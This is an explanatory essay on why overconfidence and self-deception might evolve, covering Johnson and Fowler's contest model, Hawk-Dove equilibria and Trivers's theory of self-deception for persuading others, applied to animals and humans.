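# Why overconfidence and self-deception might evolve in contests over resources

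## What overconfidence is and why its persistence is a puzzle

Overconfidence is believing oneself more capable, or more likely to win, than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have reported it in drivers, students, investors and chess players, and writers on war and finance have blamed it for disasters from the First World War to the crash of 2008. Biologists, economists and political scientists have asked whether natural selection, or any process that copies successful strategies, could favor agents who overrate themselves. Several of their theories start from a contest between two rivals who want the same thing.

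Two male deer meet beside a group of females, and each can claim the females or walk away. If only one claims them, he gets them without a fight. If both do, they fight, the stronger wins, and the fight harms both. Each male has a fair sense of his own strength but has to judge the other's from his size and antlers, so neither can be sure who would win. If one of them has a 40% chance of winning but believes it is 60%, he may enter a fight he should have avoided. He may also get the females without fighting, if the other male misjudges him too and leaves. Evolutionary theories of overconfidence concern when mistakes like this are beneficial on average, and whether they can be more beneficial than accurate beliefs.

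### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, ability or chance of success, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank among others, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

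That last test measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A well-calibrated deer that gave itself a 70% chance in each of a hundred fights would win about seventy of them.

The contest theories mainly concern overplacement against a particular rival. A deer's chance of winning depends on the gap between his strength and the other male's, so overrating himself makes him bolder only if he overrates his rival less. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but still believe they did worse than others. In one experiment they cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, when the true average has to be about 50%. Someone who made both errors would avoid contests. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted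 looked at overestimation and only about 5% at overplacement, though a separate literature on the "better-than-average" effect adds more. Evidence that people overrate their own scores doesn't establish whether they overrate their chances against a rival. Overprecision bears on contests even less directly, since an animal can be too sure of losing as well as too sure of winning.

### Why it ought to disappear

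We would naturally expect selection to remove all three errors. An animal with false beliefs about its strength picks fights that it loses or runs from fights that it would have won, so an animal with accurate beliefs should do better and leave more young. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, treat this as the null hypothesis that any evolutionary account has to reject. They also point out that a large class of economic models assumes unbiased beliefs, on the ground that learning or evolution rewards people whose beliefs are correct. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson likewise calls it natural to think that true beliefs are the most useful, but notes that people hold many false ones.

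Tournament chess shows how persistent overconfidence can be. Chess organizations give every competitor a public Elo rating, which predicts how two players will score against each other, and update it as results come in. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. The players put their true ability 89 points above their ratings and expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

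A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve, which suggests that their ratings were not simply lagging behind improving skill. The finding is relevant to the contest theories because it concerns players' beliefs about their chances of beating a rival. It is limited, though, because the weakest players overrated themselves most and the top-rated players were calibrated. The players also risked nothing by overrating themselves in an anonymous survey, whereas a deer that acts on an inflated opinion of itself can get hurt.

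It is less clear that overconfidence is a lasting trait of particular people. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, compared people's overconfidence across tasks, months and measures. They found mixed evidence, with some stability within individuals but nothing like a uniform trait. Selection can spread a strategy only if individuals differ in it and pass the difference on, but those differences need to exist only while the strategy is spreading. If overconfidence spread long ago and nearly everyone now has it, stable differences between people today could be small, so the finding counts less against the evolutionary theories than it may first seem to.

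### Belief, decision rule and act

In the deer's contest, a belief has consequences only when a decision rule, such as "claim if my chance of winning exceeds 30%", turns it into an act. Much of the dispute over these theories depends on the distinction between belief, decision rule and act.

Put numbers on the stakes. Winning a fight is worth 7 units to the deer after costs, losing one sets him back 3, and walking away is worth 0. If he expects the other male to fight, and $p$ is his chance of winning, claiming pays on average when

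$$7p - 3(1-p) > 0,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 30%. At a true chance of 40% he gains 1 unit per fight by claiming, although he loses six such fights in ten.

Two males could follow this good policy while holding different beliefs about their chances. One judges his chance accurately and claims when it exceeds 30%. The other always adds 20 percentage points to his true chance, up to a maximum of 100%, and claims when the result exceeds 50%. With a true chance of 40%, the first believes 40%, the second believes 60%, and both claim. With a true chance of 25%, they believe 25% and 45%, and both withdraw. They act alike in every contest and get the same payoffs, yet only the second is overconfident. An observer who only counted fights would see both males enter contests that they lose more often than they win, and might call both overconfident.

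This deer loses 7 units if he withdraws from a fight he would have won and 3 if he enters one he loses, so he should lean toward fighting. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, generalized this idea into error management theory, which holds that selection should have produced biased judgment where false positives and false negatives did unequal harm over evolutionary history. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that accounts of this kind are vague about what "biased" means, so the cognitive bias they defend (a systematic departure of beliefs from the evidence) may be only a behavioral bias (a lopsided pattern in acts or errors). The first deer has the lopsided pattern but no false beliefs, so showing that selection favors bold acts does not show that it favors inflated beliefs. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary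 explanations of cognitive biases*, make a related criticism of the proposals about conflict and self-deception, which they find "still lacking in crucial regards".

### Fitness, stability and the Hawk-Dove game

The models measure success as fitness, an individual's expected number of offspring. A payoff is the change in that number from adopting a strategy, and a strategy specifies what the individual will do in every situation it might face. These definitions come from *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) and don't require the animal to think. Individuals whose strategies have higher payoffs leave more descendants, so those strategies become more common.

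Strategies can spread through imitation as well as reproduction. If traders or firms that do badly tend to copy those that do well, successful strategies spread much faster than they would through births and deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses one set of equations for both processes. But according to *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), treating payoffs as fitness is a strength in explaining biological evolution and more of a challenge for cultural evolution. One difficulty is that people can copy a trader who was merely lucky.

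A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, popularized the concept by using it to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes his flank. Maynard Smith and Price showed that this restraint can benefit the individual, whereas the accepted explanation had been that it protects the species.

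Let $\pi(A \mid B)$ be the payoff to strategy $A$ against strategy $B$. Then $S$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $M$, either $\pi(S \mid S) > \pi(M \mid S)$, or $\pi(S \mid S) = \pi(M \mid S)$ and $\pi(S \mid M) > \pi(M \mid M)$. In the first case, a rare mutant playing $M$ does worse than the residents from the start. In the second, it falls behind once it is common enough to meet other mutants.

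The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or the other retreats; a Dove displays and retreats at once if the other attacks. Two Hawks fight, with equal chances of winning the resource and of being the one injured. Two Doves share the resource, or settle the matter peacefully with equal chances. Let the resource be worth 2 and an injury cost 4. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are then:

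| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

The −1 is the average of winning 2 and losing 4. In a population of Doves a lone Hawk does splendidly, earning 2 where the Doves earn 1, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks a lone Dove earns 0 where the Hawks earn −1, so Doves spread. If $x$ is the share of Hawks, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_D$ are the average payoffs to each type, the share changes at the rate

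$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(\pi_H - \pi_D).$$

When a quarter of the population are Hawks, a Hawk gets 1.25 on average and a Dove gets 0.75, so the share of Hawks rises. When three quarters are Hawks, a Hawk gets −0.25 and a Dove gets 0.25, so the share falls. At one half, both types get 0.5 and the share stays the same. In general, the equilibrium share of Hawks is the value of the resource divided by the loss from injury. If the value is greater than the loss, the whole population ends up as Hawks.

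A single strategy that plays Hawk half the time is also stable, by the second of the two conditions. The first condition doesn't decide whether it is stable, because any mutant earns 0.5 against it, the same as the residents earn against each other. But the strategy averages −0.5 against a pure Hawk, which beats the −1 that Hawks get from each other, and 1.5 against a pure Dove, which beats the 1 that Doves get from each other.

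Animals at the equilibrium earn 0.5 each, but they would earn 1 each in a population made up only of Doves. Selection can therefore maintain a trait that leaves every member of the population worse off than they could be. To explain overconfidence, we need to show that an accurate individual who joined an overconfident population would do no better than its members, even if overconfidence doesn't benefit the population as a whole.

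Overconfidence has no role in the simple Hawk-Dove game because all the animals are equally good fighters. Maynard Smith and Parker went on to study contests between unequal animals. When both contestants can perceive the difference between them, they usually settle the contest without a fight, most naturally by the weaker one giving way. Escalated fights return when their information about the difference is imperfect, as it is for the two deer, and a false belief about one's own strength could then begin to matter.

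### The rival explanations

In the contest model of Johnson and Fowler, agents who overrate themselves gain because they claim prizes that stronger but more cautious rivals leave alone, provided that the prizes are valuable enough relative to the harm from fighting. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed instead that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a person who believes a falsehood has less to hide. A biased belief might also help if rivals give way sooner to someone they expect to fight. Confidence might also increase effort and persistence, which would make winning more likely.

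There are two reasons to doubt these proposals. The first comes from the example of the deer with accurate beliefs and the 30% rule. If an unbiased agent can do just as well by changing its decision rule, the benefits of boldness do not explain why anyone should hold a false belief. This objection is strongest against the contest model, where a belief matters only through the believer's own choice to claim or withdraw, and weaker where the belief itself persuades, deters or motivates. The second reason is that part of the overconfidence psychologists measure may be an artifact of imperfect information and of the tasks they choose.

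## The contest model of Johnson and Fowler

Johnson and Fowler's model, published in *Nature* in 2011, formalizes the encounter between the two deer. Each of two agents decides whether to claim a resource without knowing what the other will do. The outcomes are the same as for the deer, and if neither agent claims the resource, it goes to waste.

The resource adds $r$ to the fitness of whoever gets it, and a fight reduces each fighter's fitness by $c$, including the winner's. In the earlier deer example, winning a fight was worth 7 and losing one −3, so $r = 10$ and $c = 3$. The benefit/cost ratio, $r/c$, matters most in the model.

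### What the agents perceive and how they choose

Each agent has a capability, $\theta$, and the agent with the higher capability always wins a fight. Agent $i$'s advantage over agent $j$ is $a = \theta_i - \theta_j$, which is positive when $i$ is stronger. Across many random pairings, $a$ is symmetric around zero, so $i$ is stronger half the time.

Agent $i$ cannot see its rival's capability exactly. In the simplest version it overrates the rival by $\varepsilon$ half the time and underrates it by $\varepsilon$ the other half, so a larger perception error $\varepsilon$ means more uncertainty. It also adds a fixed amount $k_i$, its confidence bias, to its own true capability. It claims the resource if it then seems the stronger of the two:

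$$\theta_i + k_i > \theta_j \pm \varepsilon.$$

An agent with $k = 0$ is unbiased, one with a positive $k$ is overconfident, and one with a negative $k$ is underconfident. Offspring inherit their parent's $k$, so selection can act on it.

In this model, overconfidence can benefit an agent only by changing which resources it claims. The bias doesn't make the agent stronger or change how strong it looks to its rival, so it can't help by raising effort or frightening the rival.

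An agent that stays out of a contest gets nothing, so only three outcomes affect its fitness. It can win a fight, with probability $p_W$; lose one, with probability $p_L$; or take the resource unopposed, with probability $p_O$. It gains $r$ whenever it wins or meets no opposition, and loses $c$ whenever it fights, so a contest changes its fitness on average by

$$(p_W + p_O)\,r - (p_W + p_L)\,c.$$

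All three probabilities depend on the rival's bias as well as the agent's own, so the problem is to find an evolutionarily stable value of $k$, one that no other value can invade once everyone has it.

### Why a bias as large as the error is stable

When the resource is valuable enough, the best bias is $k = \varepsilon$. An agent with this bias never abandons a resource that it would have won, because perceptual error can make the rival look at most $\varepsilon$ stronger than it is, and the bias fully offsets that error. With any smaller bias, the agent would walk away from some close contests in which it was the stronger.

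The drawback is that the agent sometimes claims the resource when it is weaker than its rival. If the rival is stronger by less than $2\varepsilon$, the agent claims whenever it underrates the rival, which happens half the time. Some of these claims succeed, because a stronger but more cautious rival may also misjudge the contest and leave. Others lead to a fight that the agent loses.

A bias larger than $\varepsilon$ has no further benefit once everyone else has $k = \varepsilon$. The agent already claims everything it could win, so extra confidence only adds claims against stronger rivals. Those rivals never back down, so each added claim lowers the agent's payoff by $c$.

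For the same reason, the popular account of the model, in which overconfident agents prosper by taking prizes from stronger but timid rivals, applies only while such rivals exist. In a population where everyone has $k = \varepsilon$, the stronger party always claims the prize, so the weaker one never takes it. Overconfidence persists there because any less confident agent would give up prizes it could have won.

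### A worked case

Let $r = 2$, $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and let $a$ follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). How often an agent claims then depends on its true advantage and its bias, as follows.

| True advantage $a$ | Share of encounters | Overconfident ($k = 1$) | Unbiased ($k = 0$) | Underconfident ($k = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 2.3% | always | always | always |
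| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | always | always | half the time |
| 0 to 1 | 34.1% | always | half the time | half the time |
| −1 to 0 | 34.1% | half the time | half the time | never |
| −2 to −1 | 13.6% | half the time | never | never |
| Below −2 | 2.3% | never | never | never |

Suppose that everyone is overconfident. In 47.7% of encounters both agents claim and fight, so each agent wins a fight in 23.86% of its encounters and loses one in 23.86%. In another 26.14% it is the stronger and its rival leaves. Its expected fitness is

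$$0.2386(1) + 0.2386(-1) + 0.2614(2) \approx 0.523.$$

Now let one unbiased agent in. A claim against these residents is worth 1.5 on average if the newcomer is stronger by less than 2, since the weaker resident fights half the time. It is worth 2 if the newcomer is stronger by more than that, and −1 if the newcomer is weaker. The newcomer therefore earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.341)(1.5) + 0.136(1.5) + 0.023(2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.341)(1) \approx 0.335,$$

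well short of what the residents earn. It misses half the prizes in the close contests that it would win, and still gets into losing fights in half of the close contests in which it is the weaker.

An underconfident newcomer does better than the unbiased one, getting about 0.403. It also gives up many prizes, but it claims only when it is the stronger, so it never loses a fight. A small reduction in confidence can therefore be worse than a large one. No other value of $k$ does as well as the residents' own.

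Overconfident agents can also take over a population that starts out unbiased. Unbiased agents earn about 0.659 each when they compete with one another. An overconfident newcomer earns about 0.847, because it always claims the prize in close contests that it would win, while its rivals often hesitate. In contests where it is weaker by less than 1, it claims exactly as often as an unbiased agent would, so its advantage over unbiased agents doesn't come from taking prizes from stronger rivals.

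As overconfident agents spread, they meet each other more often, and average fitness falls from 0.659 to 0.523. Unbiased agents waste 17.1% of the resources because both walk away, but they fight in only 17.1% of encounters. Overconfident agents never leave a resource unclaimed, but they fight almost three times as often. As in the Hawk-Dove game, selection leads to a population in which everyone is worse off.

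Fights don't have to be this cheap for the invasion to begin. Compared with an unbiased resident, an overconfident newcomer makes extra claims in two kinds of contest. When it is stronger by less than 1, each extra claim is worth $r - c/2$. When it is weaker by 1 to 2, each extra claim costs $c$. The newcomer gains overall if

$$0.341\left(r - \tfrac{c}{2}\right) > 0.136\,c,$$

that is, if $r/c$ is above about 0.90.

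### All the equilibria with two-point errors

Overconfident agents can invade a population more easily than they can take it over. At $r/c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, they can enter an unbiased population but can't hold all of it, because underconfident agents can then invade them.

To find where overconfidence becomes stable, compare an overconfident resident with an underconfident newcomer. They behave differently only when the two contestants are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If the agent is the stronger, overconfidence makes it claim always rather than half the time, and each extra claim is worth $r - c/2$, because its weaker rival fights half the time. If it is the weaker, overconfidence makes it claim half the time rather than never, and each extra claim costs $c$, because its stronger rival always fights. An agent is equally often in either position, so overconfidence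 does better when

$$r - \frac{c}{2} > c, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{r}{c} > \frac{3}{2}.$$

The size of the error and the exact spread of capabilities do not matter, as long as small differences between rivals are more common than large ones. Above 3/2, everyone ends up with $k = \varepsilon$.

At the other extreme, everyone can be underconfident, with $k = -\varepsilon$. These agents never claim when they are weaker, so they never fight each other. An overconfident newcomer gains $r$ from each extra claim it makes as the stronger party. When it is the weaker party, its rival claims half the time, so an extra claim is worth $(r - c)/2$ on average. The newcomer cannot spread if the sum of these two values is negative, which happens when $r/c$ is below 1/3.

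Between 1/3 and 3/2, each type can invade a population of the other, and they settle into a mixture. Setting their payoffs equal gives the share of overconfident agents:

$$x = \frac{3r - c}{r + 2c}.$$

The share is zero at $r/c = 1/3$, two-thirds at $r/c = 1$, and one at $r/c = 3/2$. An unbiased agent can't invade this mixture because it does worse than both types, just as it did worse than the underconfident newcomer in the worked case.

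A population of only unbiased agents can sometimes be stable too. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and standard normal $a$, it resists invasion when $r/c$ is between about 0.56 and 0.90, so whether the population ends up unbiased or mixed depends on its history. This range widens as the error shrinks and disappears once $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.35. With no perception error, accuracy is always best, because every agent can see who would win and a bias in either direction leads an agent to fight when it is sure to lose or give up a resource it is sure to win.

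### Errors of every size

Because real animals' mistakes vary in size, Johnson and Fowler also let the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, so that small mistakes are common and large ones rare. A large enough mistake is then always possible, so no finite bias can guarantee that an agent never abandons a prize it would have won. Increasing $k$ leads the agent to claim more of those prizes but also to enter more fights it loses, and the bias is stable when these gains and losses balance.

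The mixture of extremes disappears. For each combination of $r/c$ and $\varepsilon$, the population settles on one bias, which is positive when $r/c$ is above about 0.7 and negative when it is below. Unbiased agents are stable only at the value of $r/c$ where the bias changes sign. If $a$ is standard normal, that value is 0.8 when errors are tiny and falls to 2/3 as they become very large.

Overconfidence can be advantageous even when $r/c$ is 0.9, where a fight costs the winner more than the resource is worth, because overconfident individuals gain resources that their rivals leave uncontested. With errors of every size, some of these rivals are slightly stronger but happen to hesitate, so the popular account of the model fits this version better. Fowler summarized the result in an interview with Greenwood (2011), in *#42*, by saying that overconfidence makes sense whenever the resource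 is worth more than the conflict costs. That is a fair rule of thumb, though both exact thresholds for $r/c$ differ from 1.

The less certain agents are of a rival's strength, the larger the stable bias. With $r = 2$ and $c = 1$, it is roughly 0.3 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, 0.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and 1.8 when $\varepsilon$ is 2. The last figure is large, since two rivals typically differ in strength by only about 1. On these assumptions, an agent that can barely tell how strong its rival is should nearly always believe itself the stronger when the prize is worth twice the cost of a fight. If a fight costs much more than the prize is worth, greater uncertainty pushes agents just as far toward underconfidence.

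Because the bias depends on uncertainty, the theory predicts that people should be most biased about rivals they know least and most accurate about those they can assess well. A general human tendency to feel superior would not predict this pattern. The theory also predicts that people should be too timid, not just less bold, when the harm from a fight would far outweigh the value of the prize.

### Changes to the game

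The basic model assumes that a fight harms the winner as much as the loser. This overstates the harm to the winner in many animals, since the loser usually takes the worse injuries. If the winner suffers only half as much harm as the loser, the threshold for overconfidence with normal errors falls from about 0.7 to about 0.6. If the winner suffers none, as in the usual Hawk-Dove game, it falls to about 0.45. Agents that turn out to be stronger are then harmed less when they make bold claims, so selection favors a higher bias at the same prize.

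Johnson and Fowler also extended the game to three contestants. Suppose each claims the prize only when it thinks it is stronger than both others. With two-point errors, an agent with $k = \varepsilon$ still never abandons a prize it would win, and once everyone has that bias, more confidence only adds fights against a stronger rival that won't leave. So overconfidence remains stable if the prize is valuable enough, although each agent is the strongest in only a third of its encounters.

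The Hawk-Dove game is a special case of this model. An agent whose bias $k$ is far greater than any difference in capability or error of perception claims every resource, which makes it a Hawk. An equally extreme underconfident agent never claims, which makes it a Dove. When two Doves meet in this model, neither gets the resource, whereas in the usual game they share it. More moderate values of $k$ produce agents that the Hawk-Dove game leaves out, which fight some rivals and avoid others depending on how strong they look.

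Larger prizes bring more conflict in the model. With two-point errors, $\varepsilon = 1$ and standard normal $a$, nobody fights when $r/c$ is below 1/3. At $r/c = 1$, where two-thirds of the population are overconfident, 27% of encounters end in a fight, and when $r/c$ is above 3/2, 48% do. The extra fighting comes from a change in what the agents believe about themselves. Many theories without false beliefs also predict more fighting over larger prizes, so a count of fights alone would not confirm the model.

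Some later models support the general idea but not its details. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated competing states and found that moderately overconfident states did best. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) placed agents on a network where they could copy the confidence of more successful neighbors. The agents could also bluff by displaying more capability than they had, and fights could expose them to punishment. Without punishment, overconfidence and bluffing both rose to high levels. But although the ratio $r/c$ determines the outcome in the original model, changing it here barely affected the level of overconfidence, whether punishment was rare or frequent.

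The two games differ in several ways, so this isn't a clean test. In the later game, rivals mislead each other by bluffing, and being exposed ends both a rival's bluff and their overconfidence. Still, the result suggests that the thresholds of 3/2 and 0.7 are specific to one game, so they shouldn't be treated as constants to look for in nature.

### From the model to human beings

Johnson and Fowler suggest that their result may help explain why people are still overconfident, even if overconfidence contributes to market bubbles, failed policies and costly wars. The argument holds only if prizes were large and fights did little harm for most of our evolutionary past. Fowler argued to Greenwood that before people had knives, guns or perhaps even stone tools, a meal could decide whether someone survived, while a fistfight probably wouldn't kill anyone. He also thought the logic still applied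 to contests for promotion at work, where those at the top have survived many rounds of selection.

In *Evolution of Narcissism* (Dell'Amore, 2011), Johnson gave a modern example. If an island's oil is worth a hundred billion dollars and a war over it would cost ten billion, then $r/c$ is 10 and overconfidence is advantageous. But if the prize is worth little and fighting for it would cost a lot, he said, "you're much better off being cautious". He compared overconfidence to our taste for high-calorie food, which helped people when calories were scarce but causes trouble when there is a McDonald's on every corner. A decision to invade a distant country might be a similar mismatch.

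These claims are plausible but largely untested. The model requires $r/c$ to be measured in offspring, and nobody has done this for ancestral fights. Even in a fistfight, $c$ may have been large, since a man who breaks his hand may struggle to get food. Dollars are a poor substitute for offspring, because the officials who start a war don't receive the oil or have fewer descendants as a result of the war.

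It is also hard to explain a general human trait with a model that uses one fixed ratio. Our ancestors fought over scraps of food as well as over mates and territory, and they met some rivals with allies and others without, so the same person would have faced ratios on both sides of the threshold. Selection should have favored people who became overconfident about some contests and underconfident about others, unless such flexibility was hard to evolve. The model gives each agent one bias for life and all contests the same stakes, so we can't use it to determine whether a person facing mixed stakes would become overconfident in general.

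### The fixed claiming rule

The result depends above all on the rule that an agent claims the resource when it thinks it is stronger than its rival. Selection can change $k$ but not this rule, and the rule doesn't depend on $r$ or $c$. An unbiased agent won't claim the resource if its rival looks very slightly stronger, even when $r$ is a hundred times $c$.

A sensible animal would use a threshold that depends on the stakes, as the deer's 30% rule does. If it expects the rival to fight, it should claim when its chance of winning is above $c/r$. The unbiased agents in the model claim only when they seem the stronger, which is close to a 50% threshold. If the rival is sure to fight, that threshold is right only when $r = 2c$, and any chance that the rival will leave makes claiming more attractive still. Unbiased agents are therefore too timid whenever the prize is large, and a positive $k$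 corrects this.

Two-point errors make the rule look even worse. In the worked case, a rival that appears half a unit stronger is really either half a unit weaker or one and a half units stronger. Small differences are more common than large ones, so the agent is the stronger one in 73% of these encounters. An unbiased agent still leaves, while an overconfident one claims. Part of what the model counts as the benefit of a false belief is therefore the benefit of interpreting the evidence correctly. With normal errors, a rival that looks stronger usually is, but the rule still ignores the stakes.

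Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, name the arbitrary rule as one of two main criticisms of the model. The other is that valuable resources can go unclaimed because both agents decide at the same time. In nature, one animal often arrives first, and if it sees that the other has left, it can take the resource. In the worked case, unbiased agents leave about a sixth of all resources unclaimed and overconfident agents leave none, so the assumption puts unbiased agents at a disadvantage against overconfident ones.

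A related model shows that the success of overconfidence depends greatly on whether accurate agents can adapt. In *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence* (Gannon and Zhang, 2020), all players are equally able, so each has a 50% chance of winning a fight, but they differ in the chance they give themselves. Each player chooses what seems best given that belief and how often others fight. When players can't see each other's confidence, overconfident players can come to make up at least two-thirds of the population. But players with accurate beliefs do just as well, because they can fight on some occasions and hold back on others. In Johnson and Fowler's model, unbiased agents can't adjust in this way, and they die out.

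*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) answers the complaint that the model's agents ignore the stakes. It argues that the biased agents act as a fully informed rational agent would if it added a certain "risk premium" to all its decisions. Johnson and colleagues see this as a merit of the model, since a bias allows equally effective decisions with much less information. Natural selection sets $k$ over many generations, so the animal never has to work out what it would lose by fighting. They add that a bias may be faster than a calculation, use fewer resources, or evolve more easily from the machinery a brain already has.

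That argument explains why an animal might use a crude rule instead of a calculation, but it doesn't yet explain why the rule should contain a false belief. An agent with accurate beliefs that claimed the resource whenever its rival seemed less than $k$ stronger would act identically, without needing more information or arithmetic.

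## Self-deception as a means of persuading others

Robert Trivers first stated his theory of self-deception in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's book on evolution. He reasoned that if deceit is fundamental to animal communication, selection must favor the ability to spot it. That should in turn favor some self-deception, so that deceivers don't give themselves away "by the subtle signs of self-knowledge".

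Suppose a hunter wants others to follow him on a raid and will get the largest share of what they take. He can attract followers by exaggerating his skill, so at first people who exaggerate do well and become more common. Their followers suffer, because a poor leader gets people killed. Selection then favors listeners who notice signs of lying, such as a strained voice or a forced smile, and stay home. Once most listeners do this, a hunter who knows he is lying attracts few followers, while one who sincerely overrates himself still attracts them because he shows none of these signs.

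A man who overrates his courage may attract more followers, but he will also lead some raids that he should have avoided. Self-deception spreads only if the extra followers are worth more than the harm from acting on a false belief. We should therefore expect it mainly where other people's opinions matter more than the facts. A man is more likely to deceive himself about his courage than about the width of a stream he is about to jump, because he gains nothing by misjudging the stream.

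Persuasion gives a better reason for holding a false belief than the contest model does. A deer with accurate beliefs can match an overconfident one by claiming the resource more often, but the hunter with accurate beliefs can't match the sincere one as easily, because he has to lie and listeners may notice. He would do best if he could lie without being detected, since he would get the followers and still know which raids to avoid. The theory therefore works only if false beliefs evolve more easily than flawless lying.

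### The signs of a lie and the punishment for it

Thirty-five years later, Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea into a full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that people who believe their own false story avoid the difficulties that give conscious liars away. Conscious liars may be nervous about being caught, and the effort to suppress their nervousness can show in a stiff posture or a higher voice. Lying is also hard mental work, because liars have to remember the truth, invent an alternative and keep it consistent with whatever the listener already knows. This effort may make them pause more and gesture less.

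If trying to look calm creates other signs of lying, a liar can't escape detection simply by trying harder. This helps explain why selection didn't just produce better liars.

Self-deception may also reduce the punishment when the truth comes out. People usually resent a deliberate lie more than an honest mistake, and the sincere hunter whose raid fails can truthfully say he expected to win. This benefit is separate from the one in Trivers's original sentence because it doesn't require listeners to be good at reading faces.

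Von Hippel and Trivers then extend the theory from particular lies to overconfidence in general. People who sincerely think too well of themselves display more confidence than their abilities warrant, and this can help them win allies, attract mates and intimidate rivals. In 2011 there was little direct evidence for this part of the theory, because most research concerned how people mislead themselves and few experiments had tested whether this helped them mislead others. The article prompted two researchers to design such experiments independently, as they recount in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*.

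### How one mind can be both deceiver and deceived

Self-deception seems paradoxical because the same person must both know the truth and not know it. Von Hippel and Trivers resolve the paradox by arguing that a person's unconscious memories can differ from what they consciously recall, and their unconscious attitudes from what they sincerely report. For example, a man may not consciously remember cheating a friend in a game but still feel uneasy whenever someone mentions the game.

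Von Hippel and Trivers also distinguish automatic from controlled mental processes. Valdesolo and DeSteno's *The duality of virtue* (2008), which they cite, gives an example. Participants could take a short, pleasant task for themselves and leave a stranger with a long, tedious one. Most did so, and they judged their own behavior fairer than observers judged the same behavior in someone else. When they had to hold a string of digits in memory while judging, they were as hard on themselves as on others. Their first reaction was apparently accurate, and replacing it with a flattering one took mental effort.

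This finding complicates the claim that self-deception saves mental effort, since people seem to need some effort to deceive themselves. Both can be true if people make that effort beforehand. The hunter can talk himself into confidence the night before and then speak freely to his audience.

The journal published the article with a set of commentaries. In *Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) sorted the commentators' objections into ten questions and concluded that none required major changes to the theory. One question was whether self-deception requires two representations in the same mind, a false one in awareness and an accurate one outside it. In the strict sense of the word, it does. A man who has never learned that he is a mediocre hunter is mistaken about himself but isn't deceiving himself, and much of what psychologists call overconfidence could be this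 kind of ignorance.

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that self-deception can, but need not, involve storing both an accurate and a false representation, because people can also avoid taking in unwelcome information. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez (1992), participants tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed color. Those who had learned that this was a bad sign for their health waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Someone who keeps checking bad news but accepts good news at once will form an overly favorable view without ever having to store an accurate one.

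Which of these happens makes no difference to persuasion, because the person is sincere either way, but it does affect the harm that follows. A hunter who still has accurate information somewhere in his mind might act on it after his audience leaves. If he never collected the information, he has only the false belief to guide him.

Another of the ten questions was whether self-deception serves goals within the person, such as feeling happier or more motivated. The objection about decision rules applies here too, since an agent could become more willing to act without changing its beliefs. Von Hippel and Trivers put more weight on deceiving others, an explanation that avoids this objection.

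### Whether listeners catch enough liars

Selection can favor self-deception as a defense against detection only if people often detect lies. But a review of experiments by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), found that people distinguished lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. If conscious liars are already this hard to detect, believing their own lies would make them only slightly harder to detect.

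Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. The liars usually have little at stake and so little reason to be nervous. The judges don't know them and can't ask questions. When people can question a liar and compare the answers with evidence, they do much better. Hartwig and colleagues (2006) taught police trainees to hold back what they knew while questioning mock suspects and to use it at the right moment. These trainees judged about 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for trainees without this instruction.

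This reply partly undermines the theory it defends. A good questioner catches a liar by finding contradictions between the story and the evidence, and a sincere person's false story contradicts the evidence just as much. In *How people really detect lies* (2002), Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. They had mostly relied on third parties, physical evidence, confessions or what they already knew, and often found out days or months later. Self-deception would do very little to protect the hunter from being found out in these ways. It would still let him plead an honest mistake afterwards, so the evidence on detection supports the argument that self-deception lightens punishment better than the argument that it hides facial and vocal cues.

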